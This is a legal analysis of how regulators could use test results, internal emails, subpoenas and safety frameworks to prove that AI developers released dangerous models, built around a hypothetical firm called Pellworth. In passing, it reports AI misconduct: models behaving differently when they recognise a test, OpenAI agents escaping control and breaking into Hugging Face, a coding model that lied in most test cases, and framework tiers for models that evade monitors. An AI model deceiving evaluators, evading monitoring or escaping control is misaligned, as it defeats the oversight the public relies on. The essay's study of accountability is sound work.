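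The developer may also have tested a different version from the one it sold. Later training can add abilities, so a good result from February might be weak evidence about a model released in May. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, thought this might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

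Some decisions rest on judgement more than on scores. Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, the decision depended mostly on red-teaming, in which people try to draw dangerous help out of the model. Mythos had not given the testers good enough strategic judgement, ideas or technical guidance. Red-teaming may well be more realistic than a multiple-choice test, but the result depends on who the testers are and how long they have (Pellworth's biologists had four days).

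The best experimental evidence that a developer accused over biological weapons could cite in its defense is a trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no significant benefit from AI. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to complete tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus, using harmless stand-ins. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading AI models of the time, with the safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

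This result helps the defence less than it seems to, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Of the participants with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of those without, though this difference could have been chance. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

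So the trial is decent evidence against a very large effect on novices in mid-2025, but it doesn't prove that there was no effect. The paper reporting it warns against using it as a worst-case estimate.

Pellworth would do better to use the trial to challenge a case built on written test scores. The models in the trial came from companies whose best systems were already beating experts on written biology tests, yet they gave the volunteers little help with laboratory work. Both groups found YouTube the most helpful resource. A regulator relying on a high score would need to explain why Pellworth's model would help a would-be terrorist more than those models helped the volunteers.

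### METR's correction of Anthropic

An outsider with access to the developer's data can sometimes show that a published record is too reassuring. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) told investors that the company did not think it had reached that threshold.

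The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But in the private version Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to that version, calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

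In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In the same week, Cotra notes, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

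This would be useful but not conclusive evidence under a duty to tell the truth. Anthropic could reply that its best estimate really was below two, and the state laws excuse reasonable statements made in good faith. The regulator's better argument is that the public version left out a doubt that was in the private version. Arguing over whether the true figure was 1.97 or 2.03 would be pointless, because METR itself estimated about two for October and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three.

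METR's work also shows the limits of an outside review that depends on the company's consent. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR did not test the unreleased models itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models can still argue that its rate of progress hasn't changed. To use METR's conclusion in a contested case, a regulator would probably need the redacted material, or witnesses who could explain it.

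### Getting the record into evidence

Hearsay rules limit the use of statements made outside court to prove that what they assert is true. These rules are unlikely to keep a developer's test records out of evidence, but they affect how each side can use the records.

In an English prosecution, section 117 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 admits a document that someone made or received in the course of business, if the information came from a person who probably had personal knowledge of it. The judge can exclude a document whose reliability is doubtful. A score produced by software isn't hearsay, because under the Act only a person can make a "statement". But if the score's accuracy depends on something a person supplied, such as an answer key, section 129 requires proof that the key was correct.

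English courts have traditionally presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The presumption has a bad reputation because it helped convict hundreds of people who ran Post Office branches, using evidence from faulty accounting software. Errors in setting up AI tests are common enough that a careful judge would want someone to explain how the developer ran its tests.

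US federal Rule 803(6) admits records that a business regularly makes at or near the time of the events, unless the other side shows that the records are untrustworthy. It covers opinions as well as events. California's rule covers an "act, condition, or event", so in a suit under SB 53 it would admit a test score more readily than the conclusion that a model is Critical.

The regulator has an easier way to introduce that conclusion as evidence. Courts in both countries generally let one side use the other's statements against it, and a published system card is a statement by the company. The developer can't use the same rule to introduce its own good results. It would have to rely on the business-records rule or call a witness who could be cross-examined. The business-records rule might not cover a document that the developer wrote mainly to defend itself. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943),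 the US Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report as an ordinary business record because its main use was in litigation.

Someone must then explain to the court what the score means. English criminal judges admit expert evidence only if it has a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. They consider factors such as the quality of the data, the validity of the method and whether the expert has properly accounted for uncertainty. In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires the party calling an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges consider whether anyone has tested and reviewed the method, its known error rate, and whether other experts accept it. California courts require new scientific techniques to be generally accepted by scientists in the field, under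 *People v. Kelly* (1976).

A hacking test should do well on these criteria, because the attack either works or it doesn't, and another expert can repeat it. Biology tests would do less well. OpenAI set preliminary thresholds for three of its tests of Critical biological capability based partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and said that setting them was difficult. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised an earlier Anthropic report partly because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to surveys like the one it used. Nobody knows how often a model that crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds could really help to make a weapon, so the method has no known error rate. A judge might let an expert describe what Pellworth's model did in a test, but not let the expert tell the jury that the score made an attack likely.

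### Tests that nobody ran

Pellworth skipped three evaluations and ten days of a fourth, so there are no results to put in evidence. A missing test doesn't show that the model was dangerous, but it would be unfair if a developer could defeat a case by deliberately not testing its model.

*Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an English civil case, offers a partial answer. The claim was that noise on the company's ships had damaged a crew member's hearing. The company should have measured the noise but never did. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant whose breach of duty makes evidence hard to get risks adverse findings, and that the judge should treat the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically.

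The argument requires a duty to measure. Regulations made in 1999 give British employers a general duty to assess the risks that their business creates for staff and the public. Employers with five or more employees must also write down the significant findings. Failing to do so is an offence in itself, and HSE could prove it without showing that the model was dangerous. It is untested whether a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of a frontier model has to include biologists trying to misuse it, though it would be hard to assess the risk properly without something similar. In a prosecution under section 3, HSE would still have to prove a material risk. If it did, the missing tests would mostly hurt Pellworth, which would have to show that running them was not reasonably practicable.

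American law is more helpful when a record once existed. California lets jurors count a party's deliberate suppression of evidence against it, and tells them to distrust weak evidence from a party that could have produced stronger evidence. Federal courts can impose the harshest sanctions for lost electronic records only if they find that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. If Pellworth's system routinely deleted its logs after 90 days, before anyone expected a lawsuit, the regulator might have no remedy for the loss.

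A missing log entry can still prove that Pellworth skipped a test. US federal and California rules allow this inference where a business regularly recorded such events, and English civil law has a similar provision. The inference works best against a company with good records. If Pellworth logged only some of its tests, a missing entry would prove very little.

A statute could fix that. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep the records for five years after they stopped offering the model, but the 2026 amendments replaced that version. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and to keep any redacted material for five years, but it has no general rule about test logs. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI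 safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a watchdog's allegation that OpenAI left out the risk tiers it had promised. That allegation concerns OpenAI's published framework, not lost results.

The regulator could also run the missing tests itself if Pellworth had kept an exact copy of the model it released in March. The copy would have to be exact because Pellworth could say that an updated model had gained any dangerous ability after the release. Pellworth would also object that the regulator's experts were using better prompts and tools than anyone had in March. That objection is fair as to what the company could have known then, but less persuasive as to the risk, since anyone who still had access to the March model could use those prompts and tools too.

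## What can internal documents prove, and how does a regulator get them?

Pellworth's test log would show that its biologists stopped testing after four days, and its emails might show why. Suppose the lead biologist emailed the head of product on the fourth day to say that the model had given "two steps it shouldn't have", and asked for ten more days to find out whether the filter would catch the rest. Suppose the head of product replied that Pellworth couldn't give a competitor ten days and would launch on Thursday.

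A regulator could use these two emails to prove four things. The biologist's observations are evidence that the risk existed. The recipient's job shows that someone in management knew about it. The request for more time shows that a precaution was available, and the reply shows that a manager rejected it for the sake of speed. The emails are weakest as evidence of the risk itself, because the biologist may be wrong.

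### When does a regulator have to prove knowledge?

A regulator often doesn't need to prove that the developer knew of the danger. Pellworth's model would be just as dangerous if the biologist had never written. In *Exolum*, the pipeline case, the managers had expected to find nothing serious, and this made no difference to the verdict. A duty of reasonable care is also objective, so a developer that honestly overlooks an obvious danger is still in breach.

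The emails would still help. If an employee predicted a danger in writing, the company will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. If a manager worked out what a precaution would cost, the company can't easily claim that the precaution was impossible.

Pellworth's two emails could also increase the fine. The guideline that English judges use for health and safety offences treats "ignoring concerns raised by employees or others" as a sign of high culpability, and cost-cutting at the expense of safety as an aggravating factor. For a large company whose offence carried the same level of risk as Exolum's, the starting point is £600,000 for medium culpability, £1.1 million for high culpability and £2 million for a deliberate breach. The emails could plausibly raise the starting point from £600,000 to £1.1 million.

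Knowledge matters most when the defendant is an individual. Section 37 of the 1974 Act, which the Court of Appeal quoted in *R v AH Ltd*, makes a director guilty of the company's offence if it happened with the director's consent or connivance, or because of the director's neglect. Directors can't consent to what they don't know about, so a prosecutor who alleges consent must prove that the warning reached them. Neglect is easier to prove, since the prosecutor can argue that the director should have asked.

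### Ford and the wrong memo

In May 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The fuel tank ruptured, and the fire killed the driver and badly burned Richard Grimshaw, her 13-year-old passenger. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and California's Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981).

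Ford's own crash tests were evidence of the danger because they had shown that the fuel system could not meet a proposed 20-mile-an-hour safety standard. Harley Copp, a former executive who had run the crash-testing programme, testified that senior managers knew about the weakness and went ahead. A report for a management meeting in April 1971 recommended saving $20.9 million by delaying a protective cover or liner for the tank, which would cost $4 to $8 a car, from 1974 to 1976. The judges held that the jury could infer from this that Ford had put off a cheap repair to save money. Grimshaw needed that inference for punitive damages, which required proof that Ford had consciously disregarded people's safety, but not to show that the car's design was defective.

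Most people use "the Pinto memo" to mean a different document. Two Ford employees wrote it in 1973 for federal regulators who were considering a new safety standard. They estimated that the standard would cost $137 million and prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires. Counting each death as $200,000, they put the total benefit at $49.5 million. *Mother Jones* made the memo notorious in 1977 by presenting it as Ford's reason for letting Pinto drivers burn.

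Gary Schwartz, a law professor, corrected this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The memo dealt with fuel leaks in rollovers, but the Pinto's problem was rear-end collisions. It covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks from every American manufacturer and used the federal safety agency's value for a life. According to Schwartz, the judge in *Grimshaw* didn't let the jury see it. The sociologists Matthew Lee and David Ermann reported in 1999 that they found no moment when Ford's managers knowingly chose to sell an unsafe car. In their account, engineers and managers were following norms that made the design seem acceptable.

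A regulator could easily make the same mistake with an AI developer. A frightening memo about what models might do in 2028 is poor evidence about the model Pellworth released in March. Before relying on any document, an investigator should check its date, its intended readers and the product it describes.

### Documents that prove a lie

Internal documents are most powerful when they contradict what the company has told the public. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that the leading American cigarette companies had deceived the public for decades. The general counsel of one of them, Brown & Williamson, had written in 1963 that "nicotine is addictive", but in 1994 the heads of the companies told Congress that they believed it was not. The government had ample scientific evidence that smoking was dangerous and addictive, but to prove fraud it had to show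 what the companies knew, which it did largely with their own files.

The case also raised the question of whose knowledge counts as a company's. An American court had taken a broad view in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), which concerned a bank that failed to report large cash withdrawals. The judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew them all. Under that approach, Pellworth would know that its release was dangerous if one team knew the model gave harmful answers and another knew the filter was off, even if the two teams never spoke. Courts are more reluctant to combine what several employees knew to find that a company intended to deceive. When an appeals court upheld most of Kessler's decision in 2009, it could rely on evidence of what senior executives knew.

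In a more recent trial, New Mexico's attorney general accused Meta of telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when its own research indicated otherwise. In a 2021 internal survey, about 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported receiving unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. In March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act and set penalties of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal and that the state had cherry-picked the company's documents.

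New Mexico's suit against Meta is a closer model for an AI case than Grimshaw's, because the state sought civil penalties and did not have to prove that Meta had injured a particular child. But the state sued after harm had occurred. The jury heard a great deal about the children affected, whereas an AI regulator might have no victims to describe.

### A worried employee or a company finding?

The Instagram survey carried weight because it had a sample and a method, which a message from one anxious researcher lacks. Claimants against AI developers often rely on internal warnings before they can show how well founded those warnings were. In seven suits filed in November 2025, the claimants allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Florida's attorney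 general has also accused the company of ignoring internal and external safety warnings, as KAFE's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* reports.

A warning from staff is stronger evidence of danger if they rarely object to safe releases. Suppose one in ten of a developer's planned releases is dangerous, and its safety team objects to 90% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the safe ones. An objection raises the probability of danger from 10% to 25%. If the team objects to only 3% of the safe releases, an objection raises it to 77%. A regulator therefore also needs to see the team's objections to other releases, including mistaken objections.

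A warning becomes more like a company finding if it rests on test results, colleagues have checked it, and someone with authority has accepted it. Pellworth's biologist reported two specific answers that others could examine, which is far better evidence than a general feeling that the company is moving too fast. If the head of safety had then entered the danger in the company's risk register, the regulator could treat the warning as Pellworth's own conclusion.

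California's suit against OpenAI includes both kinds of statement. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, quotes current and former employees who see a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. They know the technology well, but their forecast is about AI in general and doesn't identify a dangerous model or a precaution that OpenAI should have taken. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If OpenAI did say that, the admission is far more useful because it describes the company's own experience.

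Resignation statements are usually closer to the forecast. People who leave often have confidentiality agreements, so they write about the company's culture and leave out the test results. Giving up a well-paid job is some evidence that a person is sincere, but they can still be mistaken. Such a statement is mainly useful to a regulator because it identifies a witness who can give the details under oath.

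Securities filings have the opposite weakness. Executives and lawyers approve every sentence, so the statements are clearly the company's own. But a company that leaves out a serious risk may have to compensate investors, so its lawyers list almost everything that could go wrong. A general warning that AI might cause severe harm therefore proves little. Anthropic's statement that it might imminently meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration is much better evidence, because the company was comparing its research with a published standard.

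### Inspections and subpoenas

British inspectors have the most direct way to get documents. In *R v AH Ltd* the Court of Appeal described inspection as the primary means of enforcing the 1974 Act. Under section 20, an inspector can enter a workplace at any reasonable time without a warrant and copy any document the investigation requires. The inspector can also make people answer questions and sign a declaration that their answers are true. Prosecutors can't use those answers against the person who gave them, which should make it easier for junior staff to talk. Obstructing an inspector is an offence. Inspectors can't, however, demand documents covered by legal privilege, such as a lawyer's advice. If the 1974 Act covers frontier developers, HSE could copy the emails in Pellworth's London office before anyone was hurt. It would have more trouble with emails that only the company's American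 parent controlled.

California's attorney general has no inspectors to send into AI companies, but he can issue an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony. He can do this before filing a lawsuit and without proof of a breach. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency can investigate "just because it wants assurance" that a company is obeying the law. If the company refuses, the attorney general has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, and the judge will check that the demand is reasonably specific and relevant.

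California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served such a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September 2026 and sued 47 days later. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Bonta wanted more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose.

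In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation. He claims that it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He also claims that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports his argument that nobody can know the extent of the company's violations because it has not been open about them.

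OpenAI has replied that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to. It told CNBC that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the organisations affected (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has ruled on the dispute.

Both accounts could be largely accurate, because OpenAI may have published a great deal about what its agents did and still have withheld its managers' emails. A technical report written after an attack can explain how the agents escaped, but it is a poor source for what managers knew beforehand and which precautions they had rejected. If Bonta's description is right, he sued without having received those emails from OpenAI.

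A lawsuit gives the regulator stronger tools, because each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. If a company disobeys a judge's order to produce evidence, a California court can, among other penalties, treat disputed facts as established. Until a judge has made such an order, a sparse response to a subpoena proves very little about safety, because companies routinely object to broad demands, sometimes with good reason.

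*Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), published by the Alabama Attorney General's Office, shows what a thorough regulator asks for. It contains 16 requests about the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's testing. OpenAI must identify every employee, officer and agent who has raised any concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and produce the related documents. It must also list each document it withholds as privileged and, if a document no longer exists, explain who destroyed it, when and why.

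OpenAI would have grounds to contest some of this. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that the request for names has no date limit, and that none of the 16 requests mentions a consumer in Alabama, although the state relies on its consumer protection law. But the lack of a date limit would let the state see how often OpenAI's staff objected to tests that went well.

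Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand the technical documents that providers of general-purpose models must keep, along with any other information it needs to judge whether they are complying. Article 92 lets it examine the model, including through the source code. The Commission can fine a provider even for an incomplete answer, so replying with only blog posts would be risky. But neither article allows the unannounced office searches that the Commission can carry out in competition cases, so it must mostly rely on the provider to find and hand over the right documents.

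### Who tells the regulator where to look?

A regulator can't request a specific email without knowing it exists. AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). An employee who is willing to talk can tell the regulator about undisclosed incidents and the emails that discuss them.

SB 53 protects employees from retaliation only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Pellworth's lead biologist would probably qualify, but a sales engineer who saw the biologist's email would not. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Act or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk.

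*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had sought. SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers too. California's general whistleblower law covers every employee, but only for reports of suspected lawbreaking, and SB 53 doesn't make it unlawful to release a dangerous model. Britain's broader rule protects workers who report to HSE a reasonable belief that anybody's health or safety is in danger, with no minimum number of casualties.

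SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but it does not mention journalists or private evaluators. A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 shows why that omission could matter. The company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and followed violations of its policies on sensitive information.

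An outsider can't tell from the public statements alone which account is right. Even if the researchers' account is right, what they told METR may not count as a protected report under SB 53, though complaints to their own managers might. A legislature that wants independent evaluators to find problems should probably protect employees who talk to them, at least when the developer has hired the evaluator and the employee reveals only what the evaluation needs.

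Alabama's request for names could also backfire. It would give the state a list of witnesses, but OpenAI would have to compile this list of its own internal critics. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent in early August, fifteen attorneys general had asked the company for material from any internal investigation. The Next Web reports that they also asked OpenAI to make sure that no one suffered for protected whistleblowing. It would be safer to request the concerns with a code in place of each name, and then the names of only those people whose evidence turned out to matter.

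### Will companies stop writing things down?

Lawyers for developers can object that if a regulator punishes developers over candid emails, employees will soon stop writing them. Pellworth's biologist would telephone next time instead of writing, and the head of product would have less reason to think carefully about the warning. The public would lose the evidence and be somewhat less safe.

For *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi gave nearly 500 people eligible for jury service descriptions of accidents involving a car company. They tended to punish the company more if it had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives the improvement would save. They made larger awards when the company had used a higher value for each life, even though a higher value should make a company more careful. Yet Learned Hand's formula describes this weighing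 of costs against risks, and the British test requires it. A developer that has read about the Pinto may therefore decide not to put its analysis in writing.

A firm may go to great lengths to hide evidence, as the tobacco companies did. Judge Kessler found that Philip Morris had acquired a laboratory in Germany and kept sensitive research there, and that the industry's lawyers had helped to suppress and conceal research. But the companies kept writing incriminating memos for decades, through many lawsuits, because large organisations can't easily run on conversation alone. The same is true of an AI developer with thousands of staff, whose engineers have to record what they tested and what went wrong so that their colleagues can fix it.

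The US Supreme Court was sceptical of a similar argument in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990). The university wanted to keep its confidential assessments of professors from an agency investigating discrimination, and warned that academics would stop being frank if others could read them. The court refused to create a privilege and thought the predicted harm speculative.

A legislature can also require companies to keep the records that matter most. SB 53 does this in a small way by requiring a large developer to give the employees the law covers an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If the biologist used that channel, Pellworth's directors could not later claim that nobody had told them. Such a duty works better for facts, such as test results, than for candid opinions, because the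 law can't make a researcher write "I think this is a mistake".

Limited privileges may encourage frankness. American pilots and mechanics can send confidential reports of safety problems to a programme run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally can't use those reports to punish them unless the reports involve an accident or a crime. The regulator can still act on evidence from elsewhere. An AI law could similarly protect a developer's written analysis of what went wrong, while leaving the logs and test results open to investigators. The protection would have to be narrow, or companies would label damaging documents as safety analyses to shield them.

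Legal privilege already has limits of this kind. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court protected what employees tell a company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts, so Pellworth couldn't hide a test result by copying its lawyer on the email. The privilege also doesn't cover legal advice that a company uses to further a crime or fraud. In October 2025 a judge in Washington applied that exception to advice from Meta's lawyers telling researchers to remove or limit findings about harm to teenagers.

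In Britain, section 40 gives developers their own reason to keep records, because a company has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A dated document showing that someone considered the extra precaution and rejected it for a sound reason would help it do so. If the head of product had replied that another team had already run the missing tests, and attached the results, Pellworth's lawyers would show the jury the email in the company's defence.

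## Does breaking its own safety framework put a developer in breach?

Pellworth promised in its safety framework to do two weeks of biology testing before any release, but it gave the biologists four days. Breaking a promise like this can itself be a violation, as it is under SB 53. It can also be evidence that the company failed to take reasonable care, and it can make the company's public statements deceptive. A regulator has to prove something different in each case.

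### SB 53's penalty for a broken framework

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can owe up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause does not mention intent or carelessness. The Act excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but has no such excuse for breaking the framework. Pellworth would therefore be in breach even if its head of product sincerely believed that four days were enough to comply, though that belief might reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

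The Act doesn't specify how to count violations. Pellworth skipped three evaluations and cut a fourth short, so a court could find one violation, for the release, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or four, with a maximum of $4 million. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, Gallagher argues that the cap does little to deter a company like OpenAI, then valued at $730 billion.

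An injunction could cost a developer more. California's Unfair Competition Law covers violations of almost any other statute, so the attorney general could probably use it to ask a judge to limit sales of Pellworth's model until the biologists had finished.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, covers four categories of risk and describes tiers 1 to 3 for rating a model's capabilities. Forlini reported that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that companies can choose their own rules under SB 53, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it".

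OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that its older Preparedness Framework, which it had used to rate these models, "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with specific legal requirements. That reply doesn't account for the missing tiers. OpenAI states in the newer document that this document is its framework under California's law, and warns that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

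The allegation is much stronger for some categories than for others:

| Category | Tiers in the May framework | Ratings under the Preparedness Framework | Within SB 53's "catastrophic risk"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Yes | High for GPT-5.6, Critical for Astra | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | High for both, covering biological and chemical risks | Yes |
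| Harmful manipulation | None yet | None | Not as a category |
| Loss of control | Yes, mostly "exploratory" | None, though AI self-improvement overlaps with it | Yes |

The dispute over cyberattacks and biological weapons is largely about labels. The tier 3 description for cyber offence is very close to OpenAI's definition of Critical. The allegation is weakest on manipulation because the framework has no tiers for it.

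The argument is strongest on loss of control. Tier 2 describes a model that can do an expert's work on long projects and reliably evade detection, even when people or software monitor its written reasoning. The Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for this category. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three GPT-5.6 models below High on self-improvement, but a model that is poor at improving itself can still be good at evading its monitors.

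OpenAI's best defence is its cautious wording. It promised to estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it never expressly promised to publish a tier for each model. The attorney general could respond that SB 53 requires a large developer to publish, with each new model, summaries of the risk assessments it conducted under its framework and of their results. OpenAI's internal assessment would show whether it gave Astra a tier for loss of control. If it did, it arguably left out a result that it had to summarise. If it didn't, it would have to explain why assigning one was inappropriate or impracticable weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

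### Earlier allegations

The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February about a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that this rating meant the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. But it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on proxy tests and expert judgement. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and was general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear.

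When a framework really is ambiguous, it is unclear whether a court should read it for or against the developer. In contract disputes, courts often read doubtful wording against the party that wrote it. They tend to read penalty statutes in the defendant's favour, although SB 53 tells them to interpret the Act liberally. Here the company wrote the doubtful wording and could have clarified it before the launch. Accepting every plausible reading would reward bad drafting, but penalising a company for an interpretation it had adopted in good faith and applied consistently would be harsh. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI's staff read the clause before they had a model to release.

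Gallagher describes two other cases. Google had committed to new evaluations after any "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3 Deep Think. The updated model scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model applied, then added that further tests had confirmed the update was safe. xAI had promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said that the limit didn't apply to coding models. xAI released the model in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so it could not be penalised under the Act.

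The attorney general appears not to have sought a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. In February his office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. In November the California Department of Justice filed a complaint alleging that OpenAI ignored its own policies and misled the public, but the complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute instead of SB 53. No court has therefore decided how strictly to read a developer's framework.

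### Internal rules as evidence of negligence

A company's own rules may require more or less care than the law does. American courts usually let a jury see the rules but rarely treat breaking one as conclusive proof of negligence.

*Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968) concerned a collision with a police car answering an emergency call. California's Supreme Court held that the jury should have seen the police department's own safety rules, because an employer's safety rule is some evidence of what due care requires. A California jury could still decide that a careful person would have acted differently than the rule required.

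Indiana's Supreme Court was more cautious in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002). A customer had slipped on a puddle in a store's garden area, and the jury saw Wal-Mart's manual on dealing with spills. The trial judge told the jurors that the manual was evidence of what Wal-Mart regarded as ordinary care. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because a company may choose to do more than ordinary care requires, and the company's view of what ordinary care is doesn't set the legal standard. New York's highest court held in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005) that breaking an internal rule does not establish negligence if the rule goes beyond reasonable care.

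Like the leak policy that Exolum ignored, Pellworth's two-week rule shows that the company recognised a danger and thought a particular precaution was practical. It doesn't show that every reasonable developer would test for two weeks, so a regulator should find out why Pellworth chose that period. If earlier trials showed that biologists usually needed more than a week to extract dangerous advice, stopping after four days looks careless. If someone picked two weeks because it sounded thorough, the rule is much weaker evidence that stopping early was careless.

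Courts are cautious about treating a broken promise as enough to prove negligence because they don't want to punish companies for setting themselves high standards. Suppose one developer promises 14 days of testing and completes 12, while its competitor promises four days and completes four. Under that rule, the first developer would be liable and the second would not, even though the first tested three times as long. Developers would then have a reason to promise less testing.

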